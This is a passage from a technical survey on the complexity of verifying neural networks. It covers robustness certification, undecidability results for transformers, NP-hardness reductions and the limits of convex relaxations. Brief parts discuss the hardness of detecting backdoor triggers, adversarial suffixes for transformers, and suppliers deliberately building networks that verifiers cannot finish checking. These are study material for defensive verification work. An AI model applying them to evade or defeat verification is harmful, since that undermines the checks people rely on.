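*The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) later settled the softmax case by proving undecidability for softmax encoders with two attention layers and no position encoding. Instead of tiles, the proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks whether a polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. No algorithm can answer this for every equation.

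Their encoder multiplies by taking averages. For example, a text with three a's, two b's and an end marker has six positions. If each a counts as 1 and everything else as 0, the average is 3/6. The encoder then writes 3/6 at each b and 0 elsewhere, and the new average is 6/36, which is 3 × 2 divided by the square of the length. By repeating this, an encoder can check whether the numbers of a's, b's and other symbols solve a given equation. It accepts some text if and only if the equation has a solution. Softmax can compute these averages because it weights every position equally when all the scores are the same. Equations of high degree would need many layers, but one can rewrite them as several quadratic equations, for which two layers are enough, while one layer is not enough for undecidability.

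Another theorem in the same paper resembles a familiar attack, in which the attacker adds a suffix to a fixed text. The theorem applies to any collection of texts that a program can list and where membership depends only on how often each symbol occurs. For each such collection, there is a two-layer softmax transformer such that a text w belongs to the collection exactly if the transformer accepts w followed by some suffix. No algorithm decides membership for some of these collections, so there is a single, fixed transformer for which no algorithm can tell, for every text, whether an adversarial suffix exists.

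### Limiting the length or the precision

All these proofs rely on texts of unlimited length and numbers whose precision can grow with the length of the text. Removing either makes the problem decidable. With a maximum length n, an algorithm can run the encoder on every text up to that length. The problem's theoretical difficulty then depends on how one writes n, because complexity theory measures running time against the length of the problem's description.

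If n is written as n strokes, the problem is NP-complete for any class of encoders that includes the ones in the tiling proof. If n is written in binary, it is NEXPTIME-complete. NEXPTIME is like NP, except that checking a proof may take exponential time. Twenty binary digits can express a limit of a million symbols, so an adversarial text can be exponentially longer than the description of the problem. NEXPTIME-hardness rules out a polynomial-time algorithm unconditionally, whereas NP-hardness does so only if P and NP differ.

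The other remedy is fixed-width arithmetic, in which every number has the same number of bits, however long the text. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange prove that the problem is then decidable even for texts of unlimited length. When the position encoding repeats after a fixed period, the problem is in NEXPTIME for both softmax and hardmax. With so few distinct numbers available, an encoder cannot represent everything in a very long text. If it accepts such a text, one can cut out a stretch whose length is a multiple of the period without changing the answer. Repeated cuts lead to an accepted text of at most exponential length, so an algorithm needs to check only texts up to that length. With arbitrary position encodings, the problem is still decidable, and they prove that it is NEXPTIME-hard.

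Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, prove a higher complexity for a model that looks simpler. Deciding whether their transformers accept any text is EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE contains all problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory, including everything in NEXPTIME.

| | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, fixed-width model | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
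|---|---|---|
| Attention | Softmax or hardmax, which can average over many positions | Each position copies from exactly one position; ties go to the leftmost or the rightmost |
| Information about order | A position encoding | A mask that can hide either earlier or later positions; no position encoding |
| Numbers | A fixed number of bits | Any fractions, though hardness already holds for fixed-precision whole numbers |
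| Length of the shortest accepted text | At most exponential in the size of the network, for periodic encodings | Can be doubly exponential |
| Complexity | In NEXPTIME for periodic encodings; NEXPTIME-hard for arbitrary ones | EXPSPACE-complete |

The mask accounts for much of the difference. With it, attention can find the most recent earlier position that holds a matching symbol, however far back. Bergsträßer and colleagues use this for a tiling puzzle with 2ᴺ columns and any number of rows. Each tile in the text carries its column number in binary, so attention can find the tile in the previous row by looking for the last earlier tile with the same number. A small transformer can therefore check a very wide puzzle whose only solutions are doubly exponentially long. A periodic position encoding without a mask does not let attention find the most recent match in this way. If ties under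 the same mask go to the leftmost position, attention finds the first match rather than the latest, and the complexity falls to NEXPTIME at most.

The problem remains decidable for these transformers, even with inputs of unlimited length. Because they copy values instead of averaging them, only finitely many different values can occur at any position, and an algorithm can list them. The algorithm can then translate the transformer into an exponentially long formula of temporal logic, a language for statements about order such as "every b comes right after an a". Algorithms for such formulas have existed for decades.

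The answer for transformers thus depends heavily on modelling choices. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs (Technical Report)* (2026) lists precision, the type of attention and the position encoding among the features that distinguish the many formal models in use. The claim that "transformer verification is undecidable" is incomplete without the conditions that make it true.

The situation is similar for recurrent networks, which read a text one symbol at a time and update a stored list of numbers. Bollig gives a proof that no algorithm can decide in general whether such a network accepts any text at all. But Bergsträßer and colleagues note that a network storing D numbers with k bits each has at most 2 to the power kD states. An algorithm can explore all of them. Isac and colleagues, surveying earlier work, report that verification is also undecidable for some models of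 graph neural networks, which take sets of connected points as input.

### Arbitrary programs

Some transformers write out intermediate steps before they answer. With no limit on the number of steps, idealised versions can carry out any computation a computer can. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) extends this result to softmax attention. Deciding robustness for such models is as hard as deciding it for programs in general.

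Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is locally robust. The theorem applies to any property that some programs have and others lack, as long as the property depends only on what a program computes and not on how its code is written.

No algorithm can decide robustness for every classifier, even among classifiers that always return an answer. Given any program P, we can build a classifier whose inputs are whole numbers. It labels the input 0 "safe". For any other input t, it runs P for t steps and returns "unsafe" if P has stopped by then and "safe" otherwise. If the perturbation set of 0 is all the whole numbers, an adversarial example exists exactly when P eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program.

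The impossibility applies only to confirming that no adversarial example exists. An attacker can try the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop at the first one the classifier labels "unsafe". This exact attack finds an adversarial example whenever there is one. Otherwise it runs forever, and an observer can never tell that it will not succeed. The same holds whenever a program can list the inputs in the perturbation set and the classifier always answers, as with an encoder and the set of all texts.

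For any sound certificate format that a computer can check, some classifiers are robust at an input but have no certificate of any length. If every robust input had a certificate, an algorithm could alternate between trying the next possible adversarial example and checking the next possible string of symbols as a certificate. One of the two searches would always succeed, so the algorithm would decide robustness, which is impossible.

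### Deployed models

This undecidability does not apply to a deployed model with finite precision and a finite context (a maximum input length). Such a model has finitely many possible inputs and each run takes finite time, so an algorithm can decide robustness by running the model on every input in the perturbation set and comparing the answers. The same is true of image classifiers with sigmoid units, because image files hold only finitely many pixel values and the computer rounds every result.

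Robustness is decidable for these models because they have a finite number of inputs, so an algorithm could check every relevant one. In practice, there are too many to check. If each pixel value is a whole number from 0 to 255, a 32 × 32 colour image has up to about 10 to the power 3,780 altered versions within the usual bound of 8/255. With a vocabulary of 100,000 symbols, there are 10 to the power 5,000 texts of 1,000 symbols. The open questions are about how much of this search a better algorithm can avoid.

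## How long does an exact answer take in the worst case?

Deciding whether a ReLU network has an adversarial example is NP-complete, so no exact algorithm runs in polynomial time on every network unless P = NP. The problem stays hard for networks with few inputs, narrow layers or random noise in their weights. An exact algorithm can check the activation patterns one at a time, but a network with 300 units may have up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, and faster algorithms exist for many networks. Some simpler models, such as single decision trees, have fast exact algorithms.

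### A short proof that an adversarial example exists

A problem in NP must have a short proof for every yes-answer, and the natural proof here is the adversarial example itself. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) claimed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Their argument for membership in NP was that one can guess an input, run the network on it and check the output.

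Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found a gap in this argument. A proof counts as short only if its length is at most a fixed power of the problem's length, but an input's coordinates can be any real numbers. Katz and colleagues had not shown that, when suitable inputs exist, at least one has few enough digits to meet this limit.

Sälzer and Lange closed the gap by guessing the activation pattern instead of the input. The pattern takes one bit per unit, and a checker can then solve the corresponding linear program in polynomial time. The extended version, *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, adds that the original argument works after all. If a linear program with rational coefficients has an optimal solution, it has one with a polynomial number of digits, so a short valid input exists whenever any valid input does.

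*Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) applies the same argument to robustness for networks with any piecewise linear units, when the perturbation is limited in the ℓ∞ or ℓ1 norm. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes to all coordinates. The argument doesn't carry over directly to the ℓ2 norm, because a limit on straight-line distance is not a linear condition.

### Turning a graph into a network

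We can prove that attacking a network is hard by showing that a fast exact attack would solve a problem known to be NP-complete. Maximum cut is a convenient choice. A graph is a set of points, some of which are linked in pairs. A cut divides the points into two groups, and its size is the number of links between the groups. Deciding whether a graph has a cut of size at least k is NP-complete.

Give each point i of the graph a coordinate xi between 0 and 1, and let

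g(x) = the sum of |xi − xj| over all links between points i and j.

A network with one hidden layer computes g using two ReLU units per link. If every coordinate of x is 0 or 1, x divides the points into two groups, and g(x) is the size of that cut.

The function g reaches its maximum over the cube at a corner. If we fix all coordinates but one, g is a constant plus a sum of V-shaped functions of the remaining coordinate, so it is convex and is largest at an end of the interval. We can therefore move that coordinate to either 0 or 1 without lowering g. Doing this for each coordinate in turn leads to a corner where g is at least as large as at the start. The maximum of g over the cube is therefore the size of the graph's maximum cut. Soltanalian (2026) gives this construction in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* and notes that it is closely related to earlier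 ones.

Suppose a classifier outputs "spread" when g exceeds k − 0.5 and "close" otherwise. At the center of the cube, g is 0, so the output is "close". If each coordinate may change by up to 0.5, an adversarial example exists exactly when the graph has a cut of size at least k. A fast exact attack or a fast verifier that is sound and complete would therefore solve maximum cut quickly.

The network T from earlier sections is the case where the graph is a triangle. Its threshold of 2.5 corresponds to k = 3, so the classifier has an adversarial example in the original cube exactly when some cut of the triangle includes all three links. No cut does, because two of the three points must be in the same group. The largest cut has two links, so the maximum of T is 2. For a graph with thousands of links, certifying the input means proving that none of an enormous number of cuts has k or more links.

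The problem is still hard when the radius is small. If each coordinate may change by up to r instead of 0.5, the maximum of g is 2r times the maximum cut, so the same proof works for any radius with a suitable threshold.

### The original reduction and its repair

Katz and colleagues used logical formulas instead of graphs. The problem 3SAT asks whether a formula made of brackets with three letters each can be true. The earlier example was

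(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

Their network has one input for each letter, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes "not x" as 1 − x, and a bracket with inputs x, y and z as 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z). This expression is 0 if all three inputs are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1. The brackets add up to 3 exactly when the whole formula is true.

However, the network also accepts fractions. If every letter has the value 0.5, then so does its negation, and the three terms in each bracket add up to 1.5. Every bracket then has the value 1, even if the formula can never be true. The reduction therefore needs a test that rejects inputs other than 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues proposed the test

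ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1),

which was meant to lie between 0 and a small number ε only when x is within ε of 0 or 1. But Sälzer and Lange showed that every x between 0 and 1 passes. At x = 0.5, for example, both terms are 0. They replaced the test with |x − 0.5| − 0.5, which is 0 only at 0 and 1 and again takes two ReLU units. Katz and colleagues repaired this part of the proof differently in an extended version of their paper, but Sälzer and Lange report that the gap in the membership argument remained.

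Sälzer and Lange also proved that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer and one output. With more layers, it is NP-hard even if every weight and bias is one of three values: 0, a positive number and a negative number. Rounding the weights to a few values therefore doesn't make exact verification easy in general.

These theorems concern reachability, the problem of deciding whether any input in one region leads to an output in another. Deciding whether an attack can succeed is a narrower problem, because the input region must be a perturbation set around one input and the output must be a changed label. A narrower problem can be easier, but Marro and Lombardi proved that this one is NP-complete for every ℓp norm, whether or not the attacker wants a particular label.

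When inputs have a fixed number of bits, an adversarial example is short enough to serve as proof that one exists. Deciding whether one exists is therefore in NP for every classifier that runs in polynomial time, including one with sigmoid units. Certification, which asks whether there are no adversarial examples, is coNP-complete.

### Networks with few inputs

Both reductions need one input coordinate for each point or letter, so they don't apply to networks with a small, fixed number of inputs. Such networks are easier to check. A network with d inputs and h hidden layers of n units each has at most about n^(hd) linear pieces. If h and d are fixed, this bound is polynomial in n, so an algorithm can examine every piece in polynomial time.

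Even when the exponent is fixed, the bound can be enormous. Katz and colleagues tested their verifier on networks for a prototype collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xu, with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 units. For these networks, the bound is about 50³⁰, or 10⁵¹. A better algorithm would run in time that grows quickly with d but only as a small power of n, such as 2ᵈ·n². With ten inputs and n = 1,000, this is about a billion steps, compared with 10³⁰ for nᵈ. Complexity theorists call a problem fixed-parameter tractable if it has such an algorithm.

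*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) shows that verification probably has no fixed-parameter algorithm for input dimension. The paper studies a special case of verification, deciding whether any input makes a network's output positive. For networks with one hidden layer, this problem is W[1]-hard in the input dimension. Specialists believe that W[1]-hard problems are not fixed-parameter tractable, much as they believe NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms.

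The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a graph whose points have k colours contains k points, one of each colour, that are all linked to each other. Froese and colleagues translate this problem into a network whose number of inputs, d, grows only in proportion to k. A standard hardness proof would allow many more inputs, so it would not establish hardness for small d.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is an unproved assumption that 3SAT needs exponential time. If it holds, then for any fixed number of layers, the exponent of n in the running time must grow in proportion to d. Examining every linear piece is therefore close to the best possible method in the worst case. More layers make the problem harder in the parameterised sense, and if the number of layers can grow without limit, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input.

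The running time also depends on the property being checked. An algorithm can decide in time (d + 1)ᵈ times a polynomial in n whether a network with one hidden layer ever gives two different inputs the same output. Froese and colleagues show that this advantage disappears with a second hidden layer.

### Narrow networks

We can also limit the number of units in each layer as well as the number of inputs. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) studies networks with one real input between 0 and 1 and any number of narrow layers. With one unit per layer, verification takes polynomial time because the output has few linear pieces and either never falls or never rises as the input increases. With four units per layer, deciding whether some input satisfies a condition on the output is NP-complete. The cases of two and three units are open.

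A single number can encode the true-or-false values of thousands of letters. Bournez and colleagues store each value as a base-4 digit, with 1 for true and 3 for false. For example, "true, false, true" becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 29/64. The layers extract the digits one at a time and keep track of which brackets hold.

A ReLU network computes a continuous function, so it cannot extract a number's first binary digit, which jumps from 0 to 1 at 0.5. Using the digits 1 and 3 instead leaves a gap between numbers that start with 1 and numbers that start with 3, and the function can change value within that gap.

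Most real-valued inputs are not valid codes, and the network must reject those too. A small subnetwork with two units per layer tests for this. Repeated once per letter, it outputs 0 only when the input is very close to one of the 2ⁿ valid codes for n letters. The inputs that pass form a pattern like an early stage of a fractal. Reading the digits and checking the brackets takes three units per layer, and the fourth carries the error from the validity test to the end of the network.

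Three units per layer are enough for NP-completeness if the input must be a valid code. In either case, the number of layers grows with the size of the formula, so the theorem does not cover networks that are both narrow and shallow. Those networks are easy because they have few ReLU units in total.

### Random noise on the weights

Hard networks might depend on exact coincidences between their weights, which small random changes would destroy. Similarly, the simplex method is very slow on some carefully built linear programs, but fast on average after a little random noise is added to them. This kind of study, in which an adversary chooses the problem and random noise is then added to it, is called smoothed analysis.

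Soltanalian proves in a July 2026 technical report that adding random noise to a network's parameters doesn't make exact verification easy unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a small chance of error. Specialists doubt that BPP contains NP. He adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, or about 0.0005, to every weight and bias, and rounds the results. If NP is not contained in BPP, no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network. The theorem holds even for networks with one hidden layer, inputs between 0 and 1, and original weights between −1 and 1.

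The proof uses formulas that either can be true or have at least a tenth of their brackets fail for every choice of values. Telling these two kinds apart is NP-hard. For a formula with m brackets, Soltanalian builds a network whose maximum output is a third of the largest number of brackets that can hold at once. The maximum is therefore m/3 for the first kind and at most 0.3m for the second. A threshold halfway between these values leaves a margin of m/60 on each side.

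Noise in the weights can shift the output by an amount that also grows with m, but the average shift is at most about 0.009m. As m grows, the total noise stays closer to its average, so the probability that it changes the correct answer is at most exp(−m/8). A verifier that was fast on noisy networks would therefore solve the original problem quickly, with only a small chance of error. An ordinary hardness proof would not be enough, because its two cases may differ by a single bracket, and the noise could easily exceed that difference.

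The theorem shows that the hard cases are more than isolated coincidences. It doesn't show that trained networks are hard cases, because the adversary still chooses the original network, and it leaves open what happens with larger amounts of noise.

### Several classifiers at once

Defenders sometimes use a group of classifiers, called an ensemble, so that an attacker cannot know which one will judge the input. Suppose one classifier errs when an input moves left and another when it moves right. No single change fools both, but an attacker who picks between the two changes by coin flip fools each classifier half the time. Ensembles may make attacks less effective, but they don't make exact certification easier. In *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a randomised attack can reach a given average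 error against every classifier in an ensemble.

### Backdoors and faulty weights

Some safety properties are harder to check than robustness, while others that look different from it are about equally hard. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, preprint, September 2026) classifies several of them for ReLU networks.

| Question | Form | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Does this input have an adversarial example? | There is an input | NP-complete |
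| Is this input robust? | For every input | coNP-complete |
| Does the output never fall when one coordinate rises? | For every pair of inputs | coNP-complete |
| Does the network have a backdoor trigger made from a finite list of values? | There is a trigger such that for every input | Σ2P-complete |
| Can faults in the weights produce a forbidden output? | There are weights and an input | ∃ℝ-complete |

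The third question matters in credit scoring, for example, where a risk score shouldn't fall when a risk factor rises. It has the same complexity as certifying robustness, so similar solvers can handle both.

A backdoor trigger is a patch, such as a few pixels with fixed values, that makes the network give a chosen label whatever the rest of the input is. Wurm considers triggers whose values come from a finite list, as pixel values do. Detecting one has the same form as asking whether we can fix B and C so that the formula above is true for every A and D. In the hardness proof, the letters we may choose form the patch and the others form the rest of the input. No method could decide the backdoor question for every network with polynomially many queries to a robustness verifier, even one that answered instantly, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses to a lower level, which specialists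 consider unlikely.

This proof requires patch values to come from a finite list. If a patch coordinate could take the value 0.5, the network in the proof would treat both a letter and its negation as false, which no truth value allows. Detecting triggers with arbitrary real values is still in Σ2P, but whether it is Σ2P-hard is open. Wurm suggests, without testing it experimentally, that this difference might explain why some detection methods, which search over continuous values, reconstruct triggers that nobody planted.

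Faults in the weights raise a different difficulty. Memory errors can change stored weights, and analog chips reproduce them only approximately. A verifier can model both by letting each weight take any value in a small interval. In ordinary verification, the weights are constants, so every condition within an activation pattern is linear. Here the network multiplies unknown weights by unknown values, so the conditions become polynomial equations.

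The existential theory of the reals asks whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution, and ∃ℝ is the class of problems that reduce to it. The class contains NP, and specialists believe it is larger. One reason is that a solution may be impossible to write as a short list of digits, as with x² = 2, whose solutions are irrational.

Wurm proves that checking for harmful weight faults is ∃ℝ-complete even in networks without ReLU units, for which ordinary verification is a linear program. The proof uses weights to express equations of the form a + b = c and a·b = 1, which are enough to make the problem ∃ℝ-hard. It expresses a·b = 1 by giving a connection of weight b the input a and requiring the result to be 1 in the output condition. The problem remains just as hard when the intervals allowed for the weights shrink as the network grows, so tighter manufacturing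 tolerances don't remove the difficulty. For ReLU networks, proving that no allowed fault causes harm is complete for ∀ℝ, which is to ∃ℝ as coNP is to NP.

This proof requires some weights to be shared by two connections, as weights in convolutional layers are. Wurm leaves open what happens when every connection has its own weight, or when only one weight can be faulty. In his setting, the verifier must consider every allowed combination of weights, whereas in Soltanalian's it sees the weights after they have been randomly changed once.

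### Models that are easy to check

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as "is x3 greater than 0.4?", and each path ends at a leaf with a label. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box, because each test limits only one coordinate. To decide robustness, an algorithm checks whether the perturbation set overlaps the box of any leaf whose label differs from the original input's. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means comparing two intervals for each coordinate. The number of leaves is at most the size of the tree, so this exact algorithm is fast.

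Adding up the outputs of many trees removes this advantage. Given a 3SAT formula with m clauses, we can build one small tree per clause that treats each coordinate above 0.5 as true and outputs 1 if the clause holds. The outputs sum to m exactly when the formula is true. Deciding whether changing each coordinate by up to 0.5 can raise the sum to m is therefore NP-hard, even though each tree is trivial to check alone.

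Linear classifiers are also easy. If the label depends on whether the score w1x1 + … + wdxd + b is positive, and an attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε, the largest possible change to the score is ε(|w1| + … + |wd|). Comparing this number with the original score is enough to decide whether the attacker can change the label. Wurm shows more generally that deciding robustness is in P for networks without non-linear units, for both ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbation sets.

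The problem is also in P for networks with a fixed number of ReLU units, by Sälzer and Lange's argument, because the number of patterns is then fixed. In practice, the running time depends on how many units can switch on or off within the perturbation set. For example, T is 1.6 at the input (0.9, 0.5, 0.1). If each coordinate can change by up to 0.15, their order can't change, so every unit of T stays on or stays off. A single linear program then gives a maximum of 2.2, which is below 2.5, so the input is certified. At the center of the cube, all six units can switch even for a tiny radius.

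For some models, whether the problem is easy depends on the norm. The function g is convex, so its maximum over an ℓ1 perturbation set occurs at one of the set's corners. Each corner changes a single coordinate by the full amount, up or down, so there are only 2d corners in d dimensions and an algorithm can try them all. The ℓ∞ cube has 2ᵈ corners, which is why g can encode maximum cut there.

Marro and Lombardi also list classifiers that use the sign of a quadratic polynomial as a tractable case, citing a 2019 polynomial-time algorithm by Awasthi and colleagues that either proves such a classifier robust or finds an adversarial example. For the ℓ∞ norm, this algorithm can't give an exact answer at every radius unless P = NP. Replacing each |xi − xj| in g by its square gives a quadratic polynomial that has the same values at the corners and is still convex in each coordinate, so its maximum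 over the cube is again the maximum cut. A polynomial-time algorithm must therefore leave some gap between the radius at which it proves robustness and the radius at which it finds adversarial examples.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

All of these hardness proofs construct networks from graphs, formulas or equations rather than training them on data, and they don't establish how often training produces similar networks. Marro and Lombardi explain that a result about typical cases would need assumptions about the training data and would be much harder to prove. They still expect the worst case to be relevant, because trained networks can represent functions as complex as logical formulas. This conjecture is reasonable, but a network that can represent hard problems may not do so after training.

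The evidence from small networks is more encouraging. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved several properties of the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLU units each, including that the system always reports no conflict when another aircraft is far enough away. Their verifier could ignore many of the units, which reduced the search by a factor of ten or more. Soltanalian reports steady progress in verification competitions since then, but also large differences in difficulty between benchmarks. Most complete verifiers now use branch and bound, which divides the problem into cases only where necessary.

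NP-hardness also describes how running time grows, so it doesn't identify a size at which networks become too hard to verify. If P ≠ NP, it implies that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast on every ReLU network. Developers can train networks that are easier to verify, for instance by keeping most units from switching near typical inputs. This helps less when a verifier must accept networks from anyone, because a supplier could deliberately build a difficult cut problem into an otherwise ordinary network. A sound verifier would not wrongly certify that network, but it might run out of time without an answer.

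## How much do fast approximate certificates lose?

A fast verifier usually solves a relaxation, an easier problem whose answer may understate the true radius but never overstate it. This makes the verifier sound but incomplete, and how much it loses depends heavily on the network. On the small network T, the two standard relaxations certify one third and two thirds of the true radius. In the worst case, no fast method can stay within any fixed factor of the true radius unless P = NP. Any continuous function can be closely approximated by a network that is easy to certify, but finding that network can be as hard as the original problem.

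### Intervals and triangles

The simplest relaxation is interval bound propagation, which keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number the network computes. It starts from the limits on the inputs and works forward. To add two numbers, it adds their lower limits and their upper limits. To multiply by a negative constant, it multiplies both limits and swaps them. A ReLU unit turns the limits a and b into ReLU(a) and ReLU(b). This takes little more computation than running the network.

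Interval analysis is imprecise because it doesn't track how numbers depend on each other. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates this with x − x. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval analysis bounds x − x between −1 and 1, although the true value is always 0.

The same thing happens with T, the sum of the three distances between its inputs. In the original cube, every difference such as x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1, so each of the six ReLU units outputs at most 1. Intervals therefore give an upper bound of 6. T cannot reach 6, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 would both have to equal 1.

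The triangle relaxation keeps the link between a unit's input z and its output. If z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive, then

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The right-hand side is the straight line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u. This line and the conditions that the output is at least 0 and at least z enclose a triangle, which is the smallest convex region that contains the graph of the unit. All three conditions are linear, so maximizing the network's output under them is a linear program.

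In T, l = −1 and u = 1, so each unit outputs at most (z + 1)/2. The two units for one distance have inputs z and −z, so their bounds add up to (z + 1)/2 + (−z + 1)/2 = 1, and the three distances add up to at most 3. The relaxed problem reaches this value at the center of the cube, where the relaxation allows every unit to output 0.5 although the true output is 0.

The true maximum is 2, but both bounds exceed the threshold of 2.5, so neither method certifies the input. Both methods certify it at a smaller radius. If each coordinate can be any real number within r of 0.5, every difference lies between −2r and 2r, and the bounds grow in proportion to r.

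| Method | Upper bound on T | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 12r | 0.208 |
| Triangle relaxation | 6r | 0.417 |
| Exact | 4r | 0.625 |

The triangle relaxation never does much worse than this for the larger networks that encode maximum cut. In a graph with m links, it bounds the largest cut by m. The true value is at least m/2, because dividing the points at random separates half the links on average. The certified radius is therefore at least half the true one.

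### No guaranteed factor

Other networks allow no such guarantee. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, prove that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always certify an ℓ1 radius within a factor of (1 − o(1)) ln n of the true one. Here n is the number of units, and o(1) is a term that shrinks to 0 as n grows. For 10,000 units, ln n is about 9. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the same limit applies to algorithms that take up to 2 to the power o(nᶜ) steps, for some constant c between 0 and 1.

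The proof uses set cover, the problem of choosing as few sets as possible from a list so that every item is in at least one chosen set. The network has one input coordinate per set, and all coordinates start at 0. Raising a coordinate to 1 chooses that set and adds 1 to the ℓ1 distance. The label changes only when the chosen sets cover every item. To prevent an attacker from changing the label by raising many coordinates slightly, the network counts a set as chosen only when its coordinate exceeds 1 − 1/d, where d is the number of sets. The distance to the nearest adversarial example is then almost exactly the smallest number of sets that cover every item, and approximating that number within a factor of about ln n, where n is the number of items, is NP-hard.

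The proof counts each gate that takes the maximum or minimum of many numbers as one unit. Building these gates from ReLU units makes the network larger, so counting the ReLU units instead would give a smaller constant in front of ln n, but the factor would still grow with network size.

For the ℓ∞ norm, no fast algorithm can always estimate the distance to the nearest adversarial example within a fixed factor, unless P = NP. A network can be built to change its label only if its inputs encode values that make a given 3SAT formula true. From the point where every coordinate is 0.5, there is an adversarial example within 0.5 if the formula can be true, and none at any distance if it can't. Adding a unit that also changes the label when the first coordinate passes 1,000 makes the distance at most 0.5 in the first case and over 999 in the second. An algorithm that always came within a factor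 of 1,000 could therefore tell the two cases apart and solve 3SAT. The same argument works with any other number in place of 1,000.

The loss is less extreme for networks trained on data. Weng and colleagues also developed a fast method that encloses each unit between two parallel lines, the upper of which is the top edge of the triangle. It combines the lines layer by layer into a single linear bound on the output, so it doesn't need to solve a linear program. They tested it on MNIST networks with 20 units per layer, which are small enough for the exact verifier of Katz and colleagues. With two layers, the average certified ℓ∞ radius was 0.031 and the exact one was 0.078. With three layers, the figures were 0.023 and 0.068. The method therefore certified between a third and two fifths of the true radius, and it was over 10,000 times faster than the exact verifier.

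With 1,024 units per layer, exact verification was no longer feasible, so they compared the certified radius with the distance at which an attack succeeded. That distance was about 4 times the certified radius with two layers, 7 times with three and 16 times with four. The true radius lies between the two, so the method underestimated it by at most these factors.

### The convex relaxation barrier

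A natural response is to tighten the bounds on each unit. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, tested how much this could help by computing the best such bounds. The triangle is the smallest convex region containing a single ReLU's graph, so using it for every unit gives the best result available to any method that relaxes each unit separately, as a function of its own input z.

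This limit applies to interval bound propagation, the parallel-line method, and verifiers such as CROWN and DeepPoly, which choose their lines more flexibly. It also applies to several verifiers that solve a dual problem, a reformulation in which every candidate solution gives a valid bound. Salman and colleagues prove that the best dual bound equals the best triangle bound for ReLU and many other units.

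Computing the limit takes a lot of computation because the size of each triangle depends on the unit's lower and upper bounds, l and u. The experiments solved a separate linear program for each bound, working through the network layer by layer, and then a final program for each rival label. This took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes.

The networks classified MNIST or CIFAR-10 images. Some were trained normally, some on adversarial examples, and some to do well under a relaxation. The table gives the robust error (100% minus the robust accuracy) on MNIST for networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, so attacks give lower bounds and verifiers give upper bounds. The exact solver had an hour per problem, and where it ran out of time, the robust error is known only to within a range.

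| Training and ℓ∞ radius | Attack | Exact solver | Best triangle bound | Faster, looser bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On adversarial examples, 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| For the relaxation, 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

In the second row, the exact solver certified at least 27% of the test images that the best triangle bound left uncertified. The best triangle bound improved on the faster bound by only about 10 percentage points, despite the extra computation. For the network trained with the relaxation in mind, both bounds were close to the true value.

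A second experiment measured the distance to the nearest adversarial example for ten images from each dataset. On MNIST, the distances an attack found were 1.5 to 5 times the certified distances, except on networks trained for the relaxation, where the factor was below 1.5. On CIFAR-10, it was between 1.5 and 2 for all models. Ten images are a small sample, and some of the gap may come from the attack missing closer examples. But the exact solver's results confirm that the relaxation causes much of the loss on some networks.

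### Relaxing several units together

The barrier doesn't apply to verifiers that use more information than one unit's input and output. Salman and colleagues mention semidefinite relaxations, which can relate the units in a layer to each other, and branch and bound. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports that the best current verifiers typically combine branch and bound with convex relaxations. On T, splitting into cases helps only once the cases fix the full order of the coordinates. The triangle relaxation still gives 3 if we know only that x1 is the largest, but it gives 2 in each of the six full orders.

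*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier with a tighter relaxation of single units, without considering how units interact. One way to do this is to bound a unit's output using its separate inputs instead of their weighted sum z. For example, in the cube, ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most x1 and at most 1 − x2, so it is at most the smaller of the two. The triangle's upper bound is the average of the two, (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. When x1 and x2 are both 0, the tighter bound is 0 and the triangle's is 0.5. In experiments, a fast algorithm based on the paper's relaxation outperformed the best possible algorithm subject to the barrier.

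But bounding each unit by its separate inputs doesn't improve the result for T. At the center of the cube, both bounds are 0.5 for every unit, so the total is still 3. Treating the two units for one distance together doesn't help either, because each distance can be 1 on its own. The total is too high because all three distances can't be 1 at once.

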